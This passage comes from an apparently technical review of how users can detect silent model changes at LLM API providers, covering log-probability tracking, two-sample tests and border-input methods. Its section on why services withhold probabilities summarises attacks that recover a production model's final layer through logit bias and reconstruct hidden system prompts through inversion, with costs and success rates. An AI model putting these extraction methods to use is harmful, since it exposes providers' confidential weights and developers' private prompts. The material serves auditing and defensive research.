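The threshold in the first condition depends on the endpoint, since some endpoints fluctuate much more than others. If S is normally 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, it has to reach 0.17, but if it is normally 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, it has to reach 1.60. A normal distribution is a poor guide to S, because successive values share most of their answers and a provider's routine changes can cause sudden jumps. If S were normally distributed, twelve standard deviations would be excessive, since values would exceed the mean by even five only about once in 3.5 million cases.

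The second condition excludes small changes on very stable endpoints. An S of 1.0 means the mean log probabilities moved by 1 on average, equivalent to multiplying or dividing a probability by about 2.7. The change in the worked example, with an S of 0.07, would fall far short of this condition. The live rule produces fewer false alarms but is much less sensitive than the method is in the laboratory.

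The rule also takes time to respond to a sudden change. For almost a day, the latest 24 answers still include some from the old version, so S rises gradually. Anyone who copies the rule needs to calculate the running mean and standard deviation from values before this rise. If the 100 values included the one being tested, it could be at most about ten standard deviations above their mean, and the first condition could never be met.

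Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM charts as a possible improvement. These charts add up successive deviations from the expected value, so a small but lasting shift eventually raises an alarm even if no single comparison would.

### Comparing with a local copy

Like any comparison with earlier answers, logprob tracking misses a substitution made before the first query. If the model's weights are public, the verifier can instead run a local copy and compare its log probabilities with the provider's.

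In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well log probabilities agree when the model is unchanged. They ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in six set-ups, using two versions each of vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library and two types of Nvidia GPU, the A100 and H100. They compared the log probabilities of the first 20 tokens that the answers had in common. These differed between set-ups, even near the start of the answers.

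Comparing the text was even less reliable. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services running Llama 3 or Gemma 2, and asked for the most likely token at every step. The answers never exactly matched those from local copies of the models. Cai and colleagues consider log probabilities the strongest evidence available from software alone, but not accurate enough to show conclusively whether a determined provider has changed the model.

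Differences between set-ups are harder to deal with than fluctuations within one service because they may not average out. Suppose the provider's GPU consistently returns a log probability 0.03 higher than the verifier's GPU. By repeating the request a thousand times, the verifier can measure this difference precisely but still can't tell whether the GPU or tampering caused it. In logprob tracking, the difference cancels because both sets of answers come from the provider.

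The verifier therefore has to decide how much difference to accept. Karvonen and colleagues run the reference model in several acceptable set-ups and raise an alarm only if a provider deviates more than these do. Their test compares tokens, not log probabilities, but the same problem arises. The provider and the verifier use the same random numbers to sample tokens, so any disagreement comes from the logits. More than 98% of the tokens then match. For the rest, the test measures how much higher the verifier's preferred token scores than the one the provider returned.

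Small alterations are harder to detect when the test has to accept more hardware and software set-ups. For a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the differences between A100 and H200 GPUs were so large that the main version of the test could not reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. When the provider and verifier used the same GPU type and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

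One acceptable set-up for this model, which used Hugging Face's software, differed from the reference about as much as a set-up deliberately altered to store the KV cache (the model's working record of earlier tokens) in 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face results out of their main baseline because including them would have meant accepting the alteration too. They also suggest a simpler way to set the threshold. The verifier would apply a small, tolerable alteration to a single reference set-up and flag only differences larger than the one it produces.

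A verifier can combine the two comparisons by checking the model once against a local copy, with a generous tolerance, to rule out a very different model, and then tracking logprobs to look for smaller changes. This can still miss a small alteration made before the first query, because the alteration may fall within the tolerance and would already be part of the baseline for tracking.

### Changes that log probabilities confuse or miss

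Logprob tracking cannot distinguish a change to the model from a change to the infrastructure. New GPUs, new kernels and light fine-tuning can all shift the average log probabilities. Other researchers have used log probabilities to identify the hardware and software on which a known model runs. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects the output, whatever its cause. An owner looking for tampering would still need to investigate what caused an alarm.

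Because the test compares averages, it is also weak against a provider that alters only some of the answers. If a substitute model shifts a log probability by 0.50 but answers only one request in ten, the mean moves by just 0.05. The verifier should therefore check individual values as well as means, since a shift of 0.50 would be obvious in a single answer if normal fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.02. A provider could also introduce the substitute slowly over several months, so that answers barely differ from one day to the next. Comparing each day's answers with the first recorded set would reveal this more easily than comparing them with the previous day's.

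Some changes do not affect the first token. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop. The token that ends an answer rarely matters at the first position, so its log probability there may not appear in the list. They consider such changes rare because most realistic alterations affect weights that also influence the first token.

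A fault in the random draw can also escape detection if the service reports log probabilities calculated before the draw. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that systematically excluded the most likely tokens. It went unnoticed for weeks, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. Correct log probabilities alone would not have revealed such a fault, but comparing them with the returned tokens could have.

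## Why do many services withhold probabilities?

Detailed probabilities help a verifier notice changes to a model, but they can also help someone copy the model or recover a developer's private prompt. Le Merrer and Trédan, whose tests use only labels, cite model-copying attacks as a reason for services to withhold probabilities.

### What probabilities disclose about a model

The final projection layer is the table of weights that turns a language model's last internal numbers into logits. The hidden dimension is the number of those internal numbers. Larger models usually have a larger hidden dimension, so it gives a rough idea of a model's size, which many companies keep secret.

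The dimension is the same for every prompt and can be calculated from a large enough collection of answers. Finlayson and colleagues estimated it for gpt-3.5-turbo from nearly 6,000 answers. The result was between 4,600 and 4,650, but the researchers settled on 4,096 because developers usually choose a power of two and any faulty answers would have raised the figure. Known models with this dimension have around 7 billion parameters, so the researchers infer that gpt-3.5-turbo uses a similar number for each token.

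Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) went further in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, with OpenAI's permission. For less than $20, they recovered the entire final projection layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, with hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They found the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $200 and estimated that recovering its full layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI confirmed their figure for gpt-3.5-turbo but asked them not to publish it, so the estimate of 4,096 has no public confirmation.

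This layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama, it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, about 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical use for the recovered layer, and leave open whether such attacks are a greater threat than distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the original model's answers. Their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), adds that extending the attack directly would probably not recover the whole model, because the earlier layers involve non-linear steps.

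Far fewer numbers are enough to reveal some details of how a provider runs its model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues could tell from a single answer whether a model's logits were in a 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit format. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use a 16-bit format. A provider might consider this confidential, but a verifier could use it to detect a switch to a lower-precision format. This check would miss some quantised models, since a model can store its weights in 4 or 8 bits and still compute its logits in 16.

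### Recovering hidden prompts

Probabilities also contain information about the text that came before them, including any system prompt hidden from the user. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to guess the prompt from the next-token probabilities. It recovered, word for word, 27% of the prompts given to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 23% of those given to the chat version.

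Much of this information lies in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. When Morris and colleagues replaced one word in a Wikipedia passage with a synonym, the effect on likely tokens could nearly disappear later in the text, but the probabilities of unlikely tokens still differed.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) improved prompt recovery in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. They used the probabilities for many successive tokens, because some parts of a prompt affect only later parts of the answer. Their method exactly recovered 60% of a set of coding prompts to Llama 2 Chat. The best earlier method, which used only the text of the answers, recovered 17%. Withholding probabilities therefore makes prompts harder to recover but does not fully protect them.

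The success rate also depends heavily on the model and the kind of prompt. For a set of conversational prompts, it was 13% with Llama 2 Chat and 5% with a Llama 3 model. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) continues the work on text alone, studying an attacker who sees only the model's answers but has a copy of its weights.

The risk of revealing a system prompt depends on who receives the probabilities. A company that writes its own prompt and sends it to a provider learns nothing new about it from the log probabilities returned. The risk arises only if the company passes those probabilities on to its users, or if the provider has added hidden instructions of its own.

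### What the providers changed

OpenAI and Google did not return full lists of probabilities even before these attacks. The researchers could reconstruct the missing probabilities because both companies offered logit bias, a setting that lets users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Developers use it to block unwanted words or steer the output.

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its service after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. According to the blog post, both limited users' ability to combine logit bias with log probabilities. The attack was still possible, but Carlini and colleagues estimated that it would cost about ten times as much without log probabilities. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

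The attack on the projection layer is therefore a better argument for restricting logit bias than for withholding log probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues likewise conclude that removing log probabilities would not be enough in theory, but they know of no way to recover full outputs without logit bias. Removing logit bias would inconvenience developers, but Carlini and colleagues suggest that a list of forbidden tokens could replace some of its uses.

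### Which services return log probabilities

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt to all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter and got a valid response from 710. Of these, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities on request, between 5 and 20 per token. They included every available xAI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, and open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families. The 23% is a share of endpoints, not traffic, and some providers may give more access to log probabilities through their own interfaces than through OpenRouter.

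Access can vary between interfaces even for the same model. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, but not for requests sent directly. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, the new minimum would raise the cost of hourly logprob tracking from about $0.14 to $1.70 a year per endpoint, which is still very little. Google's OpenAI-compatible interface did not support log probabilities for Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to a reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, an undated thread on Google's developer forum.

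Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are a larger gap in access to probabilities. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* note that OpenAI's reasoning models have lacked log probabilities since o1-preview, released in 2024, and can only guess why. In March 2026, a user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that several GPT-5 models returned the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", but that GPT-5.1 still returned some log probabilities.

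For GPT-5.4, OpenAI allows log probabilities only if the user switches reasoning off. Other settings can also interfere. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread from January 2026, a user reported that GPT-5.1 returned log probabilities with reasoning off, but only an empty list when the answer had to follow a fixed data format. The company's developer guide now covers GPT-6.2, so these limits may not apply to OpenAI's newest models.

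If a model's reasoning can be turned off, a verifier could test it in that mode and would probably notice a change to weights that both modes share. The test would give little evidence of whether the provider used a different model when reasoning was on. Even if a service returned log probabilities for the final answer, they would be hard to compare because the model would have written different reasoning each time.

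### The arguments on each side

Companies that withhold technical details usually cite competition and safety. As Carlini and colleagues summarise the reasoning, models are expensive to train, and attackers can do more harm if they know more about them. Companies may also shorten the lists partly to save money, since a full list of probabilities is large and expensive to send, as Finlayson and colleagues point out.

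Finlayson and colleagues accept that probabilities reveal company information, but see this as useful. The pattern in a model's outputs that reveals its hidden dimension also serves as a signature. In tests on a 70-million-parameter model, the signature distinguished one training checkpoint from those saved just before and after it. If the probabilities change but the signature stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or only part of the model. If the signature changes too, the final layer must have changed, as happens when a provider fine-tunes the whole model. Logprob tracking cannot make this distinction. Finlayson and colleagues argue that such checks build trust, and that knowing the hidden dimension doesn't let a competitor reproduce the model.

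The signature requires nearly complete lists of probabilities, so the restrictions that Google and OpenAI introduced in 2024 also made this kind of audit harder.

Chauvin and colleagues want providers to disclose changes to their models, and hope that users will demand log probabilities so they can check for changes themselves. The researchers asked four providers about suspected changes in mid-2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Users who can't get this information from a provider have to rely on outside tests.

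### Possible compromises

A provider could return enough probabilities for a verifier but too few for most of these attacks, which need far more.

| Purpose | Log probabilities used |
|---|---|
| Tracking changes (Chauvin and colleagues) | 5 to 20 per answer, from 20 answers to one prompt |
| Finding the numerical format (Zhang and colleagues) | 20, from one answer |
| Recovering a prompt (Morris and colleagues) | All 32,000 tokens, at one position |
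| Recovering a prompt (Nazir and colleagues) | About 4,200 tokens, at each of 16 or more positions |
| Estimating the hidden dimension (Finlayson and colleagues) | Thousands of tokens, for each of nearly 6,000 prompts |

A list of 20 probabilities therefore gives a verifier everything needed for tracking, but contains less than 1% of the values that Nazir and colleagues used at each position. Limiting the list works only if users cannot reconstruct the remaining probabilities with logit bias.

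Short lists can still reveal private information. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three models and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a blue sphere. The logits for "yes" and "no" mainly reflected things that affected the answer, such as blur. From longer lists of logits, simple classifiers could also predict the sphere's size and material, which the question had not mentioned, and to some extent the properties of other objects. The person who sent the picture already knows all this, but someone else might see the logits, for instance in an application's stored records.

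Rounding removes little information that a verifier could use if the steps are smaller than the normal fluctuations. For example, if a log probability varies by 0.02 between identical requests, rounding it to the nearest 0.01 hides almost nothing. It is less clear whether such fine rounding would hinder an attacker. Carlini and colleagues say that adding enough random noise to the logits would stop their attack but could also make the service less useful.

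A provider might reduce this conflict by adding noise that varies by prompt but stays the same each time a prompt is repeated. The noise would cancel out for a verifier who compares answers to one prompt before and after a change, while an attacker who combines thousands of prompts would get a different error for each. This is only a suggestion based on how the two uses differ, and the noise might not protect hidden prompts, since an attacker could train on noisy data.

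If a provider gave log probabilities only to approved auditors, competitors would not see them, but a dishonest provider could recognise the test queries. Auditors would need to check ordinary traffic too, for example by getting the log probabilities for a random sample of past requests. They would then have to trust the provider's records.

Providers have the least reason to withhold probabilities for open-weight models. Anyone can read the hidden dimension and the final layer from the published file, so log probabilities reveal nothing new about them. They might still reveal that the provider has quantised or fine-tuned the model, but a customer who chose that model would want to know this. Log probabilities could also help an attacker recover a hidden prompt, and this is probably easier than with a closed model because the attacker can practise on a local copy. A provider could address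 this by returning log probabilities only when the customer has supplied the whole prompt.

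## How can sampled text reveal a change in a language model?

When a service returns only text, a verifier can still compare how often different answers appear. It can collect hundreds of long answers from the service and from a reference model, then measure how much the two sets differ. It can also generate far fewer tokens by requesting one at a time, using prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely. A model's owner can also use its weights to search for prompts whose answers are likely to change if the model is altered.

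### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the check as two-sample testing, a standard statistical problem. The verifier sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the deployed model and a reference. The reference can be a local copy of the published weights or the same service at an earlier date. The verifier then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution.

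Counting exact repeats does not work for long answers. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so even an unaltered model may never give the same 50-token answer twice. Gao and colleagues therefore use a measure of partial similarity, the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

k(y, y′) = number of positions i at which y_i = y′_i

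They pad short answers with a special token, so a difference in length also counts. From these similarities they calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

E stands for the average, a and a′ are two answers from the reference model, and b and b′ are two from the deployed model. The first two terms measure how similar each model's answers are to one another, and the last measures how similar they are to the other model's answers. If the two models are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

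Suppose a verifier asks for three words about the weather. The reference model answers "clear and blue", "clear and bright" and "grey and blue". The deployed model answers "blue with clouds", "blue with sun" and "clear with clouds". Two answers from the same model match at 1.67 positions on average, for both models. The nine mixed pairs have only two matches between them, an average of 0.22, so the MMD is about 2.9. (Gao and colleagues scale the kernel so that an answer compared with itself scores 1, which would reduce this to 0.96.)

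To judge whether an MMD is larger than chance would produce, the verifier can use the permutation test from logprob tracking, shuffling the answers between the two groups and recalculating the MMD. A verifier with unrestricted access to the reference model can instead draw both groups from it many times and record the MMD each time. Gao and colleagues did this 1,000 times for each test.

### What the Hamming kernel picks up

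If P_i(v) and Q_i(v) are the probabilities that the reference and deployed models put token v at position i, the formula for the MMD simplifies to

MMD = Σ_i Σ_v [P_i(v) − Q_i(v)]²

The test therefore compares how often each token appears at each position and ignores how the tokens combine. If the reference model answered "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half, and an altered model did the same with "New Angeles" and "Los York", the MMD would be zero. A kernel that counts only identical answers would detect this change with enough samples, but long answers would require far too many. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because common alterations, such as quantisation and fine-tuning, usually also change the frequencies of individual tokens.

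### Results on altered models

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to continue each one for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. They compared the original 32-bit models with 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions and with a watermarked version, whose text carried a hidden statistical pattern. Each test used an average of ten answers per prompt, for a total of 250 answers, or up to 12,500 tokens, from each model. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median detection rate was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at detecting a change from 32 to 16 bits.

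Light fine-tuning was easier to detect. After 42 training steps with a low learning rate, the test detected the change in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 more than half the time. This was true even when the model was trained on computer code and tested with prompts from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning on one subject evidently changes a model's answers on others, which helps a verifier who doesn't know what the provider trained the model on.

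Commercial services often return text without marking where one token ends and the next begins, so Gao and colleagues also tried comparing characters. This lowered the detection rates for quantisation and watermarking. The test still detected every swap of one model for another, except for pairs within the Llama family, such as the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, where the detection rate was 75%.

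### Llama models at nine providers

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers, each offering one of four Llama models. Because providers commonly use 16-bit weights, they flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions. For the smaller models, they added coding and conversation prompts with answers of up to 250 tokens. These exposed more differences than the Wikipedia prompts did.

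The tests flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks AI and Replicate. Perplexity's version of the smaller Llama 3 was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

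An endpoint can be flagged even if its weights are unchanged. When Gao and colleagues asked for the continuation of a book reference, Perplexity's sample answers all had the same publisher and year, while the reference model's answers varied. They concluded that Perplexity's model was less random than the original. A provider could cause this by lowering the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens, even though the researchers had requested a temperature of 1.

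A model whose sampled text differs from the reference version's doesn't necessarily give worse answers. Across pairs of providers and reference versions, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between their text distributions, explained about 39% of the variation in how much their coding accuracy differed.

### Where long answers are not enough

Cai and colleagues repeated the test with 25 Wikipedia prompts and 50-token answers, and got much weaker results. For quantised versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate false alarms alone would produce. This is hard to reconcile with the original results from Gao and colleagues. Their median of 77.4% also covers larger models and watermarking, but they reported low detection rates only for 16-bit weights.

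A provider can also weaken the test by using a substitute model for only some requests. If the substitute answers a share s of them, every difference P_i(v) − Q_i(v) is multiplied by s, and the MMD by s². At a share of 20%, the MMD falls to 4% of its full value, and the verifier needs roughly 25 times as many answers. Cai and colleagues saw this effect with two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version, the test detected the substitution no more often than it raised false alarms.

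They also found that the MMD between honest deployments of one model can be large, even with a reputable provider, because inference software differs. As with log probabilities, collecting more answers would not solve this problem.

Classifiers trained to recognise writing style could not tell a model's answers from those of its quantised, or compressed, copy. Cai and colleagues tested this on four models, training the classifiers on 10,000 answers from the original and 10,000 from the quantised version of each. The classifiers were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same approach was about 98% accurate when the two models were unrelated.

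Verifiers with a local copy of the model can learn more from each answer. In the rank-based uniformity test that Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025, the verifier takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the local copy. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the verifier then checks how highly the local copy ranks the token that the service returned. If the two models are the same, that rank is equally likely to fall anywhere among the ranks of the local answers. The test works with services that return only text, though it requires the local copy's logits.

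*AgentProv* (2026) avoids long answers by testing which software tool a model chooses for a task. Each prompt has a short list of options, so the same answers come up repeatedly and the verifier can count exact matches. The MMD is then the sum of the squared differences in how often the two models choose each option. With enough samples, the test detects any change in these frequencies, but it can't detect an alteration that doesn't affect them.

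### One token at a low temperature

Chauvin and colleagues reduce the answer to a single token. This discards most of the information in the text, but the verifier can compensate by choosing prompts and a temperature that make the token very sensitive to changes in the model's weights.

To find the best conditions, they study small alterations. Let d_i be the rate at which the logit of token i changes as the alteration grows, and T the temperature. Their signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is then equivalent to

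SNR² = Var(d) / T²

The variance weights each token by its output probability. It is zero if the alteration shifts all the likely tokens' logits by the same amount, which would not affect the answers, and it grows as the shifts differ more from one another.

This ratio determines how well any test can do. If the alteration has size ε and the verifier draws n tokens, the best possible test misses it with a probability of about

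Φ(q − ε√n × SNR)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and q depends on the accepted false-alarm rate (1.64 for 5%). The test misses 5% of alterations when ε√n × SNR is about 3.3. The formula is an approximation for small alterations and many draws.

Lowering the temperature has two opposite effects on the ratio. Dividing by T² increases it, because a lower temperature magnifies every difference between logits. But a lower temperature also concentrates the probability on the leading token, which reduces the variance. Chauvin and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on whether there is a tie:

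- If one token leads, SNR falls to zero as the temperature approaches zero. The variance shrinks exponentially, much faster than T².
- If two or more tokens tie for the lead, SNR grows without limit. The tied tokens keep equal probabilities at every temperature, so the variance settles at a fixed value while T² keeps shrinking.

They call this a phase transition. The second case excludes alterations that move all the tied logits by exactly the same amount, which almost none do. The verifier therefore needs to know only which prompts produce ties, and nothing about the weights.

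### The case of two tokens

The result is easiest to see with two possible tokens. If the first leads the second by a logit gap of g, its probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

A small change in the gap changes this probability at a rate of p(1 − p)/T. A single draw, counted as 1 for the first token and 0 for the second, has a variance of p(1 − p). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives the Fisher information, which measures how much one draw reveals about the gap:

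I = [p(1 − p)/T]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p) / T²

With n draws, the verifier can estimate the gap with a standard error of about 1/√(nI). The table gives the information per draw.

| Temperature | Exact tie | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 20 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.45 | Practically 0 |

The choice of prompt hardly matters at temperature 1, but at temperature 0.1, a draw from a tied prompt gives about 5,500 times as much information as a draw from a prompt with a gap of 1. If an alteration shifts the gap by 0.1 and the verifier wants that shift to equal two standard errors, a tied prompt requires about 1,600 draws at temperature 1 and 16 at temperature 0.1. A prompt with a gap of 1 would require nearly 90,000 draws at temperature 0.1.

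The column for a gap of 0.1 rises and then falls because a near tie behaves like a tie only while the temperature is not much smaller than the gap. For any gap g, the information peaks at 0.44/g², at a temperature of about 0.42g. The peak is 44 for a gap of 0.1 and 4,400 for a gap of 0.01. A near tie can therefore still make a very sensitive test if the temperature suits the gap.

### When ties are rare and the numbers are noisy

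Many prompts have more than one answer at temperature zero, and Chauvin and colleagues propose rounding and numerical noise as the causes. The second half of the theorem can therefore be used in practice, even though it depends on exact ties, which theory suggests should almost never occur.

At temperature zero, two tokens with nearly equal logits will probably both appear only if there is noise. Software typically skips the random draw at that setting and returns the token with the highest logit, so without noise even an exact tie would always go to the same token. Both tokens appear if the gap between their logits is small enough for noise to reverse it occasionally.

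The noise then limits the test's sensitivity, as temperature otherwise would. Suppose noise shifts the gap by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ. For a tied prompt, the information per draw is then finite, at about 0.64/σ². If σ is 0.02, as in the earlier example of a noisy margin, this is about 1,600, the same as for an exact tie at a temperature of 0.0125 without noise. Detecting an alteration that shifts the gap by 0.02 at two standard errors takes about six draws, but detecting one that shifts it by 0.002 takes over 600. The theorem's unlimited sensitivity is therefore a good reason to look for ties, but it doesn't guarantee that the test will reveal every change.

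Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the number of requests needed to find a border input converges to a limit as the temperature approaches zero, but that many providers behave differently from that limit at exactly zero. The paper suggests that providers hard-code some behaviour at temperature zero. This could include the rule for breaking ties. Just above zero, a random draw decides between two tokens with equal logits, so both appear, whereas at zero the software may always pick the same one.

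### Finding and tracking border inputs

Chauvin and colleagues used this theory to build B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a method with two stages. The verifier carries out both stages using only ordinary requests.

1. The verifier sends each of a large number of very short prompts three times at the lowest temperature the service allows, and requests one token each time.
2. The verifier keeps the prompts that produced more than one answer. These are the border inputs.
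3. To set the baseline, the verifier sends each border input another 50 times and records which tokens appear and how often.
4. Later, the verifier sends each border input a few more times and compares the answers with the baseline.

If a prompt used to return "Yes" and "No" about equally often and now returns only "Yes", the two answers are probably no longer tied. A small change to the weights is enough to break the tie, since it only has to make the gap between the answers larger than the noise.

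The first step uses three draws per prompt to minimize the average number of requests needed to find a border input. Suppose a fraction f of the prompts are border inputs, each with two equally likely answers. Two draws from such a prompt produce both answers half the time, so finding one takes 4/f requests on average. Three draws produce both answers three-quarters of the time, and if the verifier stops as soon as two answers differ, the average falls slightly to 4/f − 2/3. Four draws are better still only if more than 75% of prompts are border inputs. At a more realistic 1%, two or three draws take about 400 requests and four take about 456. Three draws also tend to select the more useful prompts, because they detect an even split 75% of the time but a 95-to-5 split only 14% of the time.

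For the comparison in the last step, the simplest rule is to raise an alarm if the set of tokens differs from the recorded set. Suppose an unaltered model chooses evenly among k tied tokens, and the verifier draws n₁ tokens for the baseline and n₂ later. The chance of a false alarm is then at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

With two tied tokens, 50 baseline draws and ten later draws, the false-alarm rate is 0.2%. With only three later draws it rises to 25%, because three draws from an even split are identical a quarter of the time. If an alteration leaves one of the two tied tokens in the lead, the simple rule misses it only if every baseline draw also showed that token, which has a probability of less than one in a quadrillion with 50 draws. For two tied tokens and equal numbers of draws, Chauvin and colleagues prove that no test can improve on the rule's combined error rate by more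 than a constant factor, which is about ten.

Chauvin and colleagues needed an adjustable threshold to calculate an AUC, and the simple rule has none. They therefore scored each border input by the total variation between the baseline and the new answers, and averaged the scores over several inputs to improve performance. After comparing combinations, they chose five border inputs with three new draws each. If the baseline is evenly split between two answers, drawing the same one three times gives a score of 0.5, and a mixture of two and one gives 0.17. If an alteration breaks all five ties, the average is 0.5 or more. An unaltered model reaches 0.5 only if all five inputs happen to return three identical answers, which occurs about once in 1,000 tests. Using several inputs also increases the chance that the alteration affects at least one of them. Sending five inputs ten times each worked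 better than sending one input 50 times.

### How long the search takes and when it fails

In laboratory tests, Chauvin and colleagues tried 20,000 short prompts on each of nine models with up to 9 billion parameters and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model. At three requests per prompt, that is one border input for every 50 to 570 requests. On most commercial services, the search took fewer than 1,500 requests. The verifier has to repeat the search only when the baseline is out of date, such as after the provider announces an update.

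The search doesn't always succeed. The table shows the results for 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers.

| Search | At least one border input | At least five |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts | 73% | 66% |
| 2,000 prompts | 76% | 69% |
| 2,000 prompts, including endpoints that must reason first | 78% | 69% |

Doubling the number of prompts added only three percentage points, so some endpoints probably have very few border inputs or none. This could happen with a service that has little numerical noise, because it would return the same token every time even if the gap were small. A higher temperature makes border inputs easier to find but less sensitive, since prompts with larger gaps then qualify.

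Chauvin and colleagues excluded endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so these percentages mainly describe cheaper models. Reasoning models are also harder to test. If the verifier can't switch the reasoning off, every request uses extra tokens, and the verifier has to compare the first word of the reasoning instead of the answer. Two endpoints on Amazon's Bedrock service hid the reasoning, which made the search impossible. Chauvin and colleagues therefore write in their conference abstract that border inputs are easy to find on "non-reasoning tested endpoints".

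A verifier also needs to search for border inputs at each endpoint separately. If a prompt was a border input for a model at one provider, its odds of being one for the same model at another provider were 2.4 times those of other prompts. For different models, the ratio was only 1.07. The weak link between providers of the same model suggests that ties depend heavily on the provider's hardware and software, or that some providers had altered the model. A hardware change could therefore also break ties, and B3IT would not distinguish it from a change to the weights.

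### Using the weights to choose prompts

*ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea of sensitive samples to language models, so an owner doesn't have to find sensitive prompts by trial and error. Maximising the gradient directly, as He and colleagues did for images, would take too long for a model with billions of weights.

Bai and colleagues simplify the problem in two steps. They first argue that a prompt that is sensitive to one layer's weights is sensitive to the others' too, so the owner needs to consider only the last layer. They then show that the sensitivity to this layer grows with the size of the numbers that enter it. ESF therefore adjusts a prompt to maximise

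|h|² = h_1² + … + h_m²

where h_1 to h_m are the outputs of the second-to-last layer. This requires differentiating only once.

This argument leaves out part of what makes a prompt sensitive. In the formula for sensitive samples, sensitivity is the product of one factor for the strength of these outputs and another for how undecided the model is, and ESF maximises only the first. Bai and colleagues prove that the expected change in the output probabilities is at least a constant times the sensitivity, but that constant becomes tiny if one token has nearly all the probability. The proof for the first step has a similar gap. It bounds the ratio between two layers' sensitivities above and below, but one could still fall while the other rises. In an experiment on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the layers' sensitivities did rise together.

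Because answers vary randomly, ESF records every token that the unaltered model might plausibly return at chosen positions in its answer, based on the model's most likely tokens. It raises an alarm when any other token appears at one of those positions. This works at ordinary temperatures, but it cannot detect a change that only shifts probability among the recorded tokens. If those tokens were "Yes", "Sure" and "No", an altered model could return "No" six times as often as before without raising an alarm. B3IT also raises an alarm when an expected token disappears.

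The owner then picks several prompts whose internal outputs h are as far apart as possible, so that different prompts are sensitive to changes in different weights. Bai and colleagues report that five prompts give a detection rate of at least 99.2% for fine-tuning, compression and backdoors.

### Allowing for a change of temperature

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, propose a different objective. They look for prompts on which a small change to the weights would strongly affect the entropy, H, of the next token's probabilities. They also want H itself to be low, so that the unaltered model nearly always gives the same answer. The owner searches for a prompt that maximises

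|∇H| − λH

where ∇H is the gradient of the entropy with respect to the weights, and λ sets how much a high entropy counts against a prompt. The search first adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, then replaces them with real tokens that preserve as much of the sensitivity as possible.

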